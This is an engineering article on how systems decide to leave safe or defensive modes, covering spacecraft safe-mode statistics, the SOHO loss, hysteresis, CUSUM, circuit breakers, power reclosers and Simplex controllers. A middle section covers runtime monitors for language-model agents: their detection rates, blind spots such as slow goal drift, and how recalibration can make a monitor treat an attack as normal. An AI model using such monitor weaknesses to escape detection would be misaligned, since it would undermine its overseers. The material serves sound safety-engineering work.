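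Diagnosis can be slow because a spacecraft in trouble often sends very little data. Spirit's team commanded the rover to send "beeps", short radio signals that carry no data. When the rover answered a command sent at its emergency data rate, the team could infer that an on-board fault response had changed the radio settings. The times when it tried to make contact also provided clues. Some spacecraft save their last readings from before the alarm for controllers to download later. Engineers then try to reproduce the fault on a copy of the hardware on Earth, as the Pathfinder team did.

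Functions usually return in order of how much the rest of the recovery depends on them. Power and basic communication come first, then a faster radio link, then equipment checks, and finally science. When Curiosity switched computers, controllers brought it out of safe mode, then resumed using its high-gain antenna, which can send data much faster. *Very brief Curiosity update, sol 205* (Lakdawalla, 2013) reports that controllers still needed a few more days for housekeeping.

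Other missions can also affect the order of recovery. The Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter entered safe mode on February 15, 2018, because of an unexpectedly low battery voltage. It stayed in contact with Earth but stopped its observations and its relay service for the rovers on the surface. According to JPL's *Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter Mission Status Report* (2018), the team planned to finish the diagnosis, restore the relay, and then resume science. The voltage had returned to normal, but the team was still working out how the batteries behaved. Controllers ended safe mode on February 23 and expected full service to take several more days to restore.

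### How often spacecraft enter safe mode

Imken and other engineers built a database of 240 safe-mode events on 21 interplanetary spacecraft, starting with Galileo, which launched in 1989. Pujari and colleagues fitted a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for times until failure, to the times between events and to the recovery times. Its formula is

F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/θ)^β],

where F(t) is the probability that the event has happened by time t. The scale θ stretches the curve, and the shape β determines whether the event becomes more or less likely as time passes. The medians below follow from the formula.

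| | Time between events | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Shape β | 0.867 | 1.144 |
| Scale θ | 227.9 days | 59.0 hours |
| Mean | 245 days | 56 hours |
| Median | 149 days | 43 hours |
| Example | 80% within 400 days | 71.5% within 72 hours |

A mixture of two curves fits the recovery times better than a single curve. About 95% of recoveries belong to a curve with a mean of roughly two days, and the other 5% cluster around nine days. A planner who used only the average would underestimate how long an occasional recovery can take. For the time between events, a second curve did not improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameters.

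Because β is below 1 for the time between events, the risk of a new event falls as time passes. On day 10 it is about 1.6 times as high as on day 300. Spacecraft may be fragile just after a recovery, but the decline could also come from differences between spacecraft, because the model treats all 21 as one population. If some are more prone to safe mode than others, most of the short gaps will come from those, and the combined risk will appear to fall even if each spacecraft's own risk is constant.

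The model has other simplifying assumptions:

- Each gap and each recovery time is independent of the others. A difficult recovery has no effect on when the next event comes.
- No event causes another. Pujari and colleagues admit that independence may be unrealistic once such cascades are included.
- The data contain no unfinished gaps. A spacecraft that has run for three years since its last event has an open gap of at least three years, and leaving such gaps out probably makes the average too short.

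Recovery data are also incomplete. The analysis excludes Galileo's recovery times, and records for some other events are missing.

Pujari and colleagues used the curves to simulate a six-year Mars orbiter mission a million times. In 99.7% of the runs, the orbiter lost no more than about 82 days to safe mode. The simulation assumed that controllers contacted the spacecraft only every three days, so part of each outage was the wait before anyone noticed. More frequent contact would shorten the outages without changing the spacecraft, but it would require more antenna time and staff.

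### Juno's two entries in one day

NASA's Jupiter orbiter Juno is a good test of the assumption that events are independent, because it entered safe mode twice on April 4, 2025, about an hour before its closest approach to the planet and again 45 minutes after it. Both times it rebooted its computer, turned off non-essential functions and pointed its antenna at Earth, according to JPL's *NASA's Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode* (2025). Its science instruments stayed off for the rest of the flyby. By April 9, the team had restored fast data transmission and was running software diagnostics.

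Under the fitted curve, the chance of a second event within an hour and three quarters is roughly one in a thousand. But the early evidence suggested that both events happened as Juno flew through Jupiter's radiation belts. If radiation was the cause, the second event was more likely than the curve implies, because the spacecraft was still exposed to it. Juno could not have waited somewhere safer, since its orbit was already taking it past the planet.

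Juno also shows how much the rate of safe mode entries varies between missions. It had entered safe mode unexpectedly only four times since reaching Jupiter in July 2016, including the two in April. An average gap of 245 days would give about 13 entries over that period.

Spirit had a less clear-cut relapse in 2009. JPL's *Team Continues Analyzing Spirit Computer Reboots and Amnesia Events* reports that the rover worked normally for three days and then rebooted, much as it had about a week earlier. Engineers didn't yet know why, so three normal days were weak evidence that the fault was gone.

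### How recovery nearly destroyed SOHO

In June 1998, ground controllers lost contact with the Solar and Heliospheric Observatory (SOHO), a joint European and American spacecraft. The official investigation by NASA/ESA (1998) found no fault on board and attributed the loss of contact to a series of errors on the ground.

SOHO's safe mode used thrusters to keep the spacecraft facing the Sun and a gyroscope, gyro A, to measure its roll. A second one, gyro B, triggered an alarm if the roll was too fast. During routine work on June 24, a command sequence turned off gyro A to reduce wear. The sequence should also have enabled the software that restarts this gyro whenever safe mode begins, but somebody had left out that command. The safe mode had therefore lost its roll sensor before anyone needed it. The rest took less than five and a half hours (times are in Universal Time):

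1. **23:16.** Another command error had left gyro B reading 20 times the true roll rate. This false alarm put SOHO into safe mode. Controllers corrected gyro B but did not notice that gyro A was off.
2. **02:16.** Controllers moved SOHO to the next stage of recovery, which also relied on gyro A. The computer fired thrusters to correct a roll that did not exist, and this created a real one. Gyro B detected it correctly, and SOHO returned to safe mode at 02:35.
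3. **03:53.** Gyro A showed no roll while gyro B showed a changing one. Controllers decided that gyro B was faulty and turned it off.
4. **04:11.** They began the same recovery step again. The thrusters spun SOHO up as before, but this time there was no roll alarm. At 04:38, it had tilted far enough from the Sun to trigger safe mode for the third time. Without a working roll sensor, safe mode could not stabilise it.
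5. **04:43.** Controllers lost contact.

The original alarm was false, so almost all the danger came from the attempts to leave safe mode. Each attempt restored a function that depended on the gyro nobody had checked. The team then declared gyro B faulty, which removed the one sensor that was correctly detecting the problem. Standard procedure required a formal review before declaring such an important part faulty, but the team did not hold one.

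The team was also in a hurry. The designers had intended safe mode to give controllers at least 48 hours to understand a problem, but the team started the first recovery after about two hours and the second after 46 minutes. They had a packed schedule of manoeuvres and calibrations that week. The investigators think the team had false confidence because a similar shortcut in March had sent SOHO straight back into safe mode without lasting harm.

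Finding SOHO and bringing it back took three months, according to SciTechDaily's *A Lost Spacecraft Came Back and Changed How We See the Sun*. By December 3, all its instruments were working again, but the SOHO Re-Certification Board warned in *Conclusions and Recommendations* (1998) that the spacecraft no longer had a spare roll gyro, which made any future recovery riskier. The last gyro failed on December 21 and sent SOHO into safe mode again, as ESA's *SOHO in safe mode* (1998) reports. This time, controllers kept it stable with real-time commands from the ground.

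Waiting the full 48 hours in June might not have been safe either, because the safe mode was unreliable without gyro A and SOHO was already rolling abnormally after the second alarm. The investigators' stronger point is that the team could have prevented the loss at any time during the emergency by checking whether gyro A was spinning. SOHO had stored its last three sets of readings from before each alarm, and the team's own instructions required them to look at these before starting a recovery.

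## How to decide that the danger has passed

SOHO's controllers twice began to leave safe mode without checking that the gyroscope they needed was running. An exit condition can require such a check. The simplest exit condition compares one reading with a threshold and ends the defensive mode as soon as the reading is on the safe side of that threshold.

### One threshold, then two

Suppose a warehouse robot slows down when a person is within 3 metres and speeds up when the person is further away. If someone stands almost exactly 3 metres away, sensor errors will put about half the readings on each side of the threshold. With ten independent readings a second, the robot would change mode about five times a second, which engineers call chattering.

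A system can also switch rapidly between modes without any sensor error. A motor that shuts down at 80°C and restarts below 80°C will begin to cool as soon as it stops, so it will restart almost immediately and soon be too hot again.

The usual fix is to use separate thresholds for entry and exit. The robot might slow down within 3 metres but speed up only beyond 3.5, and between the two it stays in its current mode. The same hysteresis keeps an overloaded service stuck, but here the designer adds it on purpose and chooses its size. The gap should be larger than the sensor's usual error, but a wide gap causes lingering, because a person working at 3.3 metres could keep the robot slow all day.

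If the reading can change by only a limited amount per step, the gap also ensures a minimum time between alarms. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (Wang, 2026) proves this for a monitor that decides when to ask a language model for a diagnosis. In the simplest case, the signal falls to δ₀ after an alarm, has to reach δ to set off the next one, and rises by at most L per step. The alarms are then at least (δ − δ₀)/L steps apart. A person who walks 0.15 metres between readings would need at least four readings to cross the robot's half-metre gap. On simulated jet-engine data, the shortest intervals averaged 1.6 to 2.2 times this bound. The minimum is no longer guaranteed if a faulty sensor's reading jumps by a metre in one step.

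A fixed gap is awkward when readings vary a lot in size. *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Hespanha and Morse, 1999) uses a relative margin instead. Its supervisor keeps a running error score for each of several controllers and switches only when the current controller's score is at least 1 + h times the lowest score. With h = 0.2, the current controller's score must be at least 20% higher than the lowest.

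### A minimum stay

Large swings in a reading can cross both thresholds in quick succession. Designers can therefore add a minimum dwell time, which keeps the system in defensive mode for a set period even if the readings improve.

It matters a lot whether new alarms restart the timer. If they do, the system has to get through an unbroken quiet period, and false alarms can keep interrupting it. Take a detector that gives one reading a second and has a 1% chance of a false alarm each time. A perfectly safe system that needs one minute of quiet will wait 83 seconds on average. If it needs five minutes, the average wait is 32 minutes, and if it needs ten, the average is 11.5 hours. (For n quiet readings in a row, each with probability q, the average is (1 − qⁿ)/((1 − q)qⁿ) readings.)

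Amazon Web Services' *Circuit breaker pattern* warns of a similar bug in software. When several parts of a program call the same failing service, the first failure should set the time-out, and later calls must not keep extending it.

Usually, only the defensive mode should have a minimum stay. Hespanha and Morse point out that a nonlinear system forced to keep each controller for a fixed time may go out of control before that time is up. A minimum stay in normal operation would carry the same risk, because the agent could not respond to a new alarm until the stay ended.

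### What the average dwell-time result guarantees

Switching between modes can do harm even if each mode is safe by itself. Control theorists call a system stable if it settles down after a disturbance, and a system that switches between two stable modes at the wrong moments can be unstable. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2017) describes the intuition that each switch can add "energy" to the system, and that energy needs time to dissipate.

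The simplest safeguard is a strict minimum time between switches. Hespanha and Morse proved that an average is enough. Their condition is that the number of switches in any period of length T is at most

N₀ + T/τ,

where τ is the average dwell time and N₀, the chatter bound, allows for short bursts. If every mode is stable and τ is long enough, disturbances die away exponentially, even if some switches come close together. (This holds for linear systems, and for nonlinear ones that meet some extra conditions.)

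Suppose that a disturbance halves every 10 seconds in either mode and that a switch can at most quadruple it. The system needs up to 20 seconds to undo the growth from one switch, so if switches come more than 20 seconds apart on average, the disturbance shrinks in the long run. But three quick switches could first make it 64 times as large, so a machine that would break if the disturbance grew tenfold also needs a limit on how many switches can happen in quick succession.

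Della Rossa and Tanwani (2024), in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, give a counterexample in which a stay that is long enough as a strict minimum is too short as an average. An engineer who has tested a system with a 20-second minimum stay therefore can't assume that a 20-second average is also safe.

Hespanha and Morse also show that their relative margin can keep switching slow on average, even with noisy readings, so a well-chosen margin can partly replace a timer.

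The theorem's main limitation for defensive modes is that it assumes every mode is stable, and normal operation may be unstable while the danger persists. *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) describes extensions to systems with some unstable modes, which generally require the system to spend enough of its time in the stable ones. But a dwell time only limits the harm from switching, so a system can switch as slowly as the theorem requires and still return to normal operation before the danger has passed.

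### What a quiet reading is worth

To judge whether the danger has passed, a system needs to know how much each reading should change its estimate. Suppose that danger is present 1 time in 1,000. The alarm detects it 90% of the time and goes off falsely 1% of the time when there is no danger. Out of a million cases, the numbers work out like this:

| Readings so far | Cases with danger | Cases without danger | Chance of danger |
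|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| An alarm | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| An alarm, then one quiet reading | 90 | 9,890 | 0.9% |
| An alarm, then two quiet readings | 9 | 9,791 | 0.09% |

Most alarms are false because danger is rare. A quiet reading occurs in 10% of dangerous cases and 99% of safe ones, so two quiet readings return the probability of danger to roughly what it was before the alarm. The table is based on the assumptions that the danger neither starts nor ends between the first reading and the last, and that the readings are independent.

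Readings taken close together are often not independent. If a camera misses a person because of glare, it will probably miss the same person a tenth of a second later. Suppose that each reading has a 50% chance of repeating the one before. The first quiet reading still counts in full, since it can't be a repeat of the alarm, and it lowers the chance of danger to 0.9%. But a second quiet reading lowers it only to 0.5%, and it takes five quiet readings rather than two to get below 0.1%. If every later reading copies the first quiet one, the chance stays at 0.9%.

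The problem is worse if the danger can disable the detector. Suppose that in 5% of the dangerous cases, the detector stops working after the alarm and every later reading is quiet. Then 45 of the 900 dangerous cases still look quiet however long the system waits, and the chance of danger never falls below about 0.47%. Similarly, SOHO's gyro A showed no roll only because it was off. Taking more readings from the same sensor doesn't help, but using an independent sensor or testing the detector does.

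### Weighing harm against delay

How low the chance of danger should be depends on what the two errors cost. Let p be the chance that the danger is still present, H the cost of leaving while it is, and W the cost of waiting for one more reading. Leaving now has an expected cost of pH. If the system waits and then leaves only after a quiet reading, it pays W, but the detector catches 90% of dangers, so the expected harm falls to 0.1pH. Waiting is cheaper if

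W + 0.1pH < pH, which means p > W/(0.9H).

The system should therefore leave once p falls below W/(0.9H). (This leaves out the further delay if the next reading is a false alarm, which makes waiting slightly more expensive.) If each reading costs $10 in lost work, the alarm from the table gives these results:

| Cost of a premature exit | Leave when the chance of danger is below | Quiet readings needed |
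|---|---|---|
| $100 | 11% | 0 |
| $1,000 | 1.1% | 1 |
| $10,000 | 0.11% | 2 |
| $100,000 | 0.011% | 3 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.0011% | 4 |

With independent readings, a harm ten times as large requires only about one more quiet reading. With the detector that can go blind, a system with $10,000 at stake would never reach its threshold, because more quiet readings eventually add no information. It needs some other check.

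The harm from waiting, W, can also change. A stopped robotaxi may do little harm in its first minute but a lot once an ambulance is behind it, so it can then resume driving at a higher chance of danger. W should include any danger the defensive mode itself creates, such as when the car is stopped in a motorway lane.

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. Wang proves that if an estimated probability is never wrong by more than ε, and the system treats a situation as safe whenever the estimate is θ or less, then the chance that a situation is dangerous and the system treats it as safe is at most θ + ε. The best of the four methods Wang tested had an average error of about 6 percentage points, and the bound requires the largest error, not the average. With errors of that size, a threshold of 0.11% gives hardly any assurance. A team that wants a very low threshold needs enough data on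 real exits to check it.

### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

Counting quiet readings wastes information, because a reading just below the alarm threshold counts as much as one far below it. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from the 1950s that keeps a running total of the evidence for a change:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ).

Here zₜ measures how unusual the reading at step t is, and κ is an allowance that the method subtracts at each step. The alarm goes off when S passes a threshold.

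Suppose z averages 0 in normal conditions and 1 during a mild fault, with a standard deviation of 1. With κ = 0.5, the total stays near zero in normal conditions and rises by about 0.5 per reading during the fault, so it reaches a threshold of 5 after about ten readings. A rule that triggers on a single reading above 3 has a similar rate of false alarms but takes 44 readings on average to detect the fault.

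A mirrored version could detect the return to normal. It starts from zero when the alarm goes off and adds up evidence in the other direction:

Rₜ = max(0, Rₜ₋₁ + κ − zₜ).

Once conditions are normal, R rises by about 0.5 per reading, so with an exit threshold of 5 the system can leave after about ten readings. One stray reading of 3 lowers R by 2.5, which delays the exit by about five readings, whereas a timer that restarts with every alarm would start over. If the fault continues, R mostly stays near zero, but it will still reach 5 by chance roughly once in 900 readings. Raising the threshold makes such premature exits rarer but delays correct exits by about two readings for each extra point.

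Keeping a separate total for the exit avoids the long delay that can come from waiting for the original total S to fall below its threshold. After a fault that lasts 1,000 readings, S would be around 500, and it would take about another 1,000 normal readings to fall that far. This is the same integrator windup as in the overheated room.

### Two monitors for language models

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) uses CUSUM to monitor language-model agents. The monitor learns from healthy runs to predict an agent's next step, and the prediction error serves as z. It keeps separate totals for the content of each step, the model's uncertainty about its words, and data about its actions, such as which tools it used. The highest total triggers the alarm. Scoring each step takes about 200 microseconds, far less than asking a second model to judge it.

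Across nine sets of real runs, the monitor detected between 48% and 100% of the cases in which an agent got stuck repeating itself, but only 20% at most of those in which a tool returned the wrong document. None of the monitors of this kind that Dubey tested detected slow drift away from the goal. CUSUM is good at adding up small surprises, but a gradual enough change may not produce any.

Dubey also tested recovery by rolling a run back to a checkpoint (the last step at which the agent had gathered facts) and continuing from there with new calls to the model. Among 55 runs with wrong results, a plain retry fixed 16%. Telling the agent which check had failed, without giving it the right answer, fixed 45% and raised the success rate across all 120 runs from 52% to 73%.

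However, fixed checks had flagged those runs, for instance by recomputing a total from the tools' results. Recovery after CUSUM alarms was much less successful. In 25 runs with deliberately injected faults, all 21 alarms led to a repair attempt, but retries fixed only one type of fault, a change of goal, in four of five runs. If a tool was broken, the retry got the same broken result.

A rollback can free an agent from a bad context, because it discards the steps that led to the alarm. If the cause lies outside those steps, the agent will probably enter defensive mode again. A rollback is also not evidence that the danger has passed, so an agent that rolls back after a suspected attack still needs an exit condition.

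Schirmer and colleagues studied a latched alarm, which never clears once it is triggered. This makes sense for a single output. Each sequence in their data has one label, safe or unsafe, and an answer that gives instructions for a weapon at step 3 is still unsafe if step 10 is harmless. Stopping the answer also does little harm, because the user can ask again.

A single label can't describe a long task, because an agent can check a suspicious file, find it harmless and still have hundreds of useful steps left. Removing the latch from the formula would let the agent continue, but nobody would know how often it did so wrongly. Schirmer and colleagues' method uses labelled sequences to control the rate of false alarms. To control premature exits in the same way, developers would need examples labelled with when the danger ended.

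Schirmer and colleagues suggest running more targeted safety checks once an alarm goes off, and those checks could also inform the decision to leave emergency mode. Their results on math problems are a reason to use a more accurate detector for that decision than for the first alarm. At a false-alarm rate of around 30%, a separate model that scored each step caught more than 90% of wrong solutions, while the original model's own word probabilities caught about half. To save compute, a system could monitor the word probabilities all the time and run the separate model only when deciding whether to leave emergency mode.

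### When the defensive mode hides the evidence

Sometimes a system gets no useful readings while it is in defensive mode. A robot standing still can't detect whether its wheels would still slip. An open circuit breaker blocks all requests, so none can succeed and show that the service has recovered. In these cases, a reading that shows no danger is about equally likely whether or not the danger has passed, so waiting for more such readings doesn't help. The system has to test the conditions with an action that would do little harm if the danger is still there.

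The half-open state of a circuit breaker is a trial of this kind. Microsoft's default settings for its .NET software keep the breaker open for 5 seconds before the trial. If the fault persists, Microsoft suggests increasing the wait from a few seconds to a few minutes. Instead of using a timer, the breaker can regularly ping the service, either by repeating an operation that failed earlier or by calling a special health check. Repeating the operation probably gives better evidence, because a service may pass its health check and still fail at real work.

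A few successful trials can rule out a serious fault but not a mild one. A service that fails half of its requests will pass three trials in a row one time in eight, and ten in a row one time in a thousand. But a service that fails 5% of its requests will pass ten in a row 60% of the time. This is a good reason for a probation period after the trials.

Power companies have used physical trials for decades to check whether a fault has cleared. Most faults on overhead lines are brief, as when a branch touches a wire and falls away. An automatic recloser cuts the power when it detects a fault, waits, and switches the power back on. If the fault is still there, the recloser cuts the power again. After a set number of failed attempts, it "locks out", leaving the power off until people intervene.

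ABB's *Distribution Automation Handbook* explains how engineers choose the settings. The first retry typically comes after 0.2 to 2 seconds, and later ones after 10 to 180 seconds. The wait has to be long enough for the hot, electrically charged air around the fault to disperse, or the arc will start again. After each retry, the recloser also waits for a "reclaim time" before it treats the retry as a success and resets its count of attempts. If this time is too short, the recloser treats a permanent fault as a series of new ones and never locks out. Engineers usually rule out retries for some faults, such as a broken wire on the ground, because restoring power won't fix them. Data from 59 Finnish utilities show that each further retry helps much less than the one before.

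Trials can be disastrous when conditions change. *Electricity-caused fire*, a chapter of the Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission's report on the Australian fires of February 7, 2009, describes how a recloser switched the power back on three times after a line fell near Kilmore East. The line arced for a total of 3.6 seconds, when it would have arced for only 0.2 seconds without the retries. According to expert evidence, the fire probably would not have started if the retries had been disabled.

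Normally, 70–75% of faults on these networks are brief, and a retry saves customers an outage of one to three hours. On the day of the fires, only 32% of the faults on one company's network were brief, so retries were less likely to work on a day when a failed one could do the most damage.

The Powerline Bushfire Safety Taskforce's *Final Report* (2011) recommended adjusting the number of retries according to the fire danger. In the table, a "slow" trip takes longer to cut the power than a "fast" one, so fuses near the fault have time to work.

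| Conditions | Trips before lockout | Retries |
|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous days (about one a year), areas where fires would do most damage | 1 fast | 0 |
| Other days with a total fire ban, same areas | 2 fast | 1 |
| Days with a total fire ban, other rural areas | 1 fast, 1 slow | 1 |
| All other days and areas | 2 fast, 2 slow | 3 |

This is a practical way to weigh harm against delay. The taskforce also counted the harm from power cuts, since people need electricity to pump water and follow news of a fire.

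Its estimates also suggest that the length of a trial matters more than whether there is one. On single-wire rural lines, new reclosers would cut the chance of starting a fire by about 50% with no retry and 45% with one fast retry, but by only 10% if the second trip is slow. A software agent might do the equivalent by opening a suspicious file in an isolated copy of its workspace, with a strict limit on what can happen there.

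### When the world has changed for good

An out-of-distribution alarm may never stop when the inputs that triggered it have become normal, for example after the warehouse a camera watches is renovated or a company replaces the model inside its agent. Waiting and trials don't help, because the inputs still look unfamiliar even if every trial succeeds, so the alarm returns immediately.

This effect can be large. After learning from runs of one model, Qwen 2.5, Dubey's monitor was tested on another, Llama 3.1, doing the same tasks with the same tools. It raised false alarms on 75% of the healthy runs, and its score for telling good runs from bad was 0.527, hardly better than guessing (0.5). Recalibrating it on healthy runs of Llama 3.1 raised the score to 0.885.

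Recalibration updates the detector's baseline to match current normal behavior. The computation is quick (1.7 seconds for Dubey's monitor), but collecting recent runs and making sure they are healthy is hard. Recalibrating just because an alarm has lasted a long time is dangerous. If an attack or a hidden fault caused the change, a detector recalibrated on the new data will treat that attack or fault as normal and stop flagging it.

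Some systems adjust their thresholds automatically. Wang compared three such methods against a fixed threshold. Their average losses, compared with the best threshold in hindsight, were roughly 40–55% of the fixed threshold's, a clear improvement. But they took between 142 and 267 steps to settle after a shift in the data, and the system still has to operate safely during that time.

Automatic adjustment can also make a detector less sensitive. In an example from Microsoft, operators let a database overload pass by itself, and the system then raises the error rate needed to trigger the next alert. Microsoft presents this as more efficient because the circuit breaker can handle the overload without intervention. However, the higher threshold would delay the warning of an overload that doesn't pass.

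A safer approach is to have people or an independent check confirm that a sample of the new cases is harmless, recalibrate the detector on that sample, and then test that it still catches known dangerous cases. Until then, the system can keep its restrictions on actions that could do serious harm and lift the rest.

Checks that test for harm directly are less likely to need recalibration. Dubey's fixed checks compared an agent's stated total with the figures its tools had returned, and verified that the agent had made every required call. They worked on Llama 3.1 without changes, catching all 110 failed runs and flagging none of the 10 healthy ones. Such checks only work for tasks where software can verify the result, but on those tasks an agent can leave defensive mode without waiting for conditions to look familiar again.

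## How robots and control systems hand control back

Once a system has determined that the danger has passed, its cautious part has to hand control back to its capable part. Control engineers have studied this handover most closely in the Simplex architecture, which has three components. The advanced controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe, often because it is a neural network. The baseline controller is simple enough for engineers to verify, and may do little more than brake. The decision module switches control between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used this design to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while it was running. Zheng and colleagues now propose it for robots and vehicles that rely on large AI models.

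### When to take control and when to return it

A moving machine needs time to stop, so the decision module has to act before the machine does anything dangerous. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The decision module therefore works with a smaller set of states, the recoverable set, which contains every state where the baseline controller could take over and keep the machine safe from then on.

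The decision module takes control away from the advanced controller when the forward switching condition holds, meaning that the next command could put the machine outside the recoverable set within one time step. It gives control back when the reverse switching condition holds. The two conditions must never hold at once, or the module would return control and immediately take it away again.

A robot braking from speed v with deceleration a travels v²/2a before it stops. If its top speed is 2 m/s and it brakes at 2 m/s², it needs 1 metre to stop from full speed. If it updates its commands every 0.1 seconds, it can travel another 0.2 metres before the brakes act. A decision module that always assumes the robot is moving at full speed will therefore take control when the nearest obstacle is 1.2 metres away.

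If it also returned control at 1.2 metres, the advanced controller could head for the obstacle at full speed and lose control again one step later. The robot wouldn't crash, because each takeover would still come in time, but it might make little progress. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, prevent this with a margin of m time steps. Leaving out some small safety allowances, their rule returns control when the distance is at least

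m · v · Δt + v²/2a,

where v is the maximum speed and Δt is the length of a time step. For the robot above, this gives:

| Margin m | Control returns at | Shortest time until the next takeover | Narrowest corridor where control can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 m | None guaranteed | 2.4 m |
| 3 | 1.6 m | 0.2 s | 3.2 m |
| 5 | 2.0 m | 0.4 s | 4.0 m |
| 10 | 3.0 m | 0.9 s | 6.0 m |

The last column shows how a large margin causes lingering. The rule uses the distance to the nearest obstacle in any direction, and a robot in a corridor 3 metres wide is never more than 1.5 metres from a wall. With m = 5, it would stay under the baseline controller for the whole corridor, even if the advanced controller would only drive straight ahead.

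Phan and colleagues also describe a rule that avoids this, in which the decision module simulates the advanced controller for a number of steps from the current state and returns control if no takeover would occur. This rule takes into account what the controller would do, while the distance rule considers only where the robot is. However, the simulation needs a good model of the robot and its surroundings.

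Phan and colleagues point out that the choice of reverse condition does not affect safety, because the forward condition is still active after control returns. If control returns too early, the only consequence is another takeover. This is a big advantage over recoveries like SOHO's, where controllers turned off the sensor that would have raised the next alarm. But the forward condition only protects against dangers that the designers included when they worked out the recoverable set.

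### Retraining the controller before it returns

In the original Simplex architecture, the advanced controller stayed off after a takeover until a person re-enabled it. There was some sense in this, since an unchanged controller may well make the same mistake again. Phan and colleagues made the return an explicit part of the design, and they also used the time in fallback to correct the controller:

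1. While the baseline controller drives, the neural network keeps proposing commands, but none of them reach the machine. Engineers call this shadow mode.
2. A simulation works out what each proposed command would have done over one time step.
3. A command that would have triggered a takeover earns a large penalty. Any other command earns a reward that depends on how well it serves the task.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the network using these examples.

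The network never learns from the baseline controller's commands, because it might learn to copy that controller's caution. A test on a simulated pendulum suggests another reason. Phan and colleagues trained some networks on examples in which a safe command from the baseline controller replaced each unrecoverable one. In testing, these networks issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, while networks penalized for their own unrecoverable commands never issued one. A network that sees only the corrected commands apparently doesn't learn which of its own commands to avoid.

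The main test used a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. The baseline controller took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and drove for about 71,000 time steps, with one network update per step. Phan and colleagues tested the network by itself from 1,000 starting positions, before and after this retraining. The number of runs in which it would have triggered a takeover fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

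These 71,000 updates helped more than three million additional steps of ordinary training, probably because they concentrated on situations the rover got into. After 20,000 updates, the rover triggered fewer takeovers but ran out of time in 49 runs, up from 35. That number later fell to 22. A robot returned to service partway through retraining may therefore be safer but less useful.

The second test was an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Nothing can remove insulin after an overdose, so the baseline controller turns off the pump. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network, and it reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs but never did so after retraining.

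These are strong results, but the tests were easy in some ways. The pancreas network was deliberately poor, so it had much room to improve, and the rover's obstacles were in the same places in training and testing. Both tests were simulations in which the controllers knew the full state of the system. The rover also used the distance rule, which returns control once the rover is far enough from obstacles, whether or not the retraining has worked. The pancreas controller used the look-ahead rule, which tests the retrained network.

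### What later versions changed

Each robot in a group needs its own rule for handing control back. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) gives every robot its own decision module, so one robot can be in fallback while its neighbours operate normally. The module returns control to the robot's normal controller when the robot's safety score is more than m times the takeover threshold, which guarantees at least m steps before the next takeover.

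*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes another version, which doesn't require verifying the baseline controller in advance. At every step, the baseline controller proposes a plan that starts with the advanced controller's next command and ends in a safe state, for instance with the machine at rest. The decision module checks the plan and stores it if it passes. If the plan fails, the machine follows the last one that passed. Control returns to the advanced controller as soon as a new plan passes, so there is no separate exit condition, but the basic rule also has no margin to prevent rapid switching between controllers.

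A decision module that rejects every new plan can be proved safe but is useless, so the 2021 paper also proves a second property, transparency. This means that if the advanced controller issues only recoverable commands, the machine always carries them out. Transparency is effectively a guarantee against lingering, although it assumes that the baseline controller always finds a safe plan if there is one and that the decision module never rejects that plan.

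Real systems can fall well short of this. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, built a controller for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. The robot returns control to its learned controller only if the predicted state is safe and 12.45 seconds have passed since the takeover. They chose this minimum stay because it was the longest the baseline controller needed, in simulation, to bring the robot back to its path. On a simulated track with sharp corners, the results were:

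| Controller | Average speed | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 0.730 m/s | 1.375 m |
| Baseline controller alone | 0.490 m/s | 0.539 m |
| Both, with switching | 0.492 m/s | 0.708 m |

The switching kept the robot within its limit but eliminated almost all of the learned controller's extra speed. The robot travels about 6 metres during the minimum stay, and the straight parts of the track are only 7.5 to 10 metres long. The learned controller therefore regains control shortly before the next corner, where it may well lose it again. Jäger and colleagues suggest using an average dwell time, which would allow some earlier returns but require stricter monitoring.

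An overly cautious estimate of the recoverable set also causes lingering, because the baseline controller then takes over more often than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) addresses this by choosing among several baseline controllers and computing their safe regions while the machine runs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends cooperation between the safe and learned components from control commands to perception.

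### Auto GCAS

The advanced controller can also be a person. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) protects F-16 pilots who are about to fly into the ground, for example because they have passed out. According to a U.S. Air Force account, the system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, it warns the pilot. If the pilot doesn't react, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at 5 G (five times the force of gravity), and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path.

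Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 G, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the system's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives an older count of 12 saves involving 13 pilots.

Auto GCAS is latched, meaning it keeps control until it meets a release condition. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the machine is back in the safe set. An unlatched version might return control when the aircraft could only just avoid the ground, and an unconscious pilot could not steer it clear.

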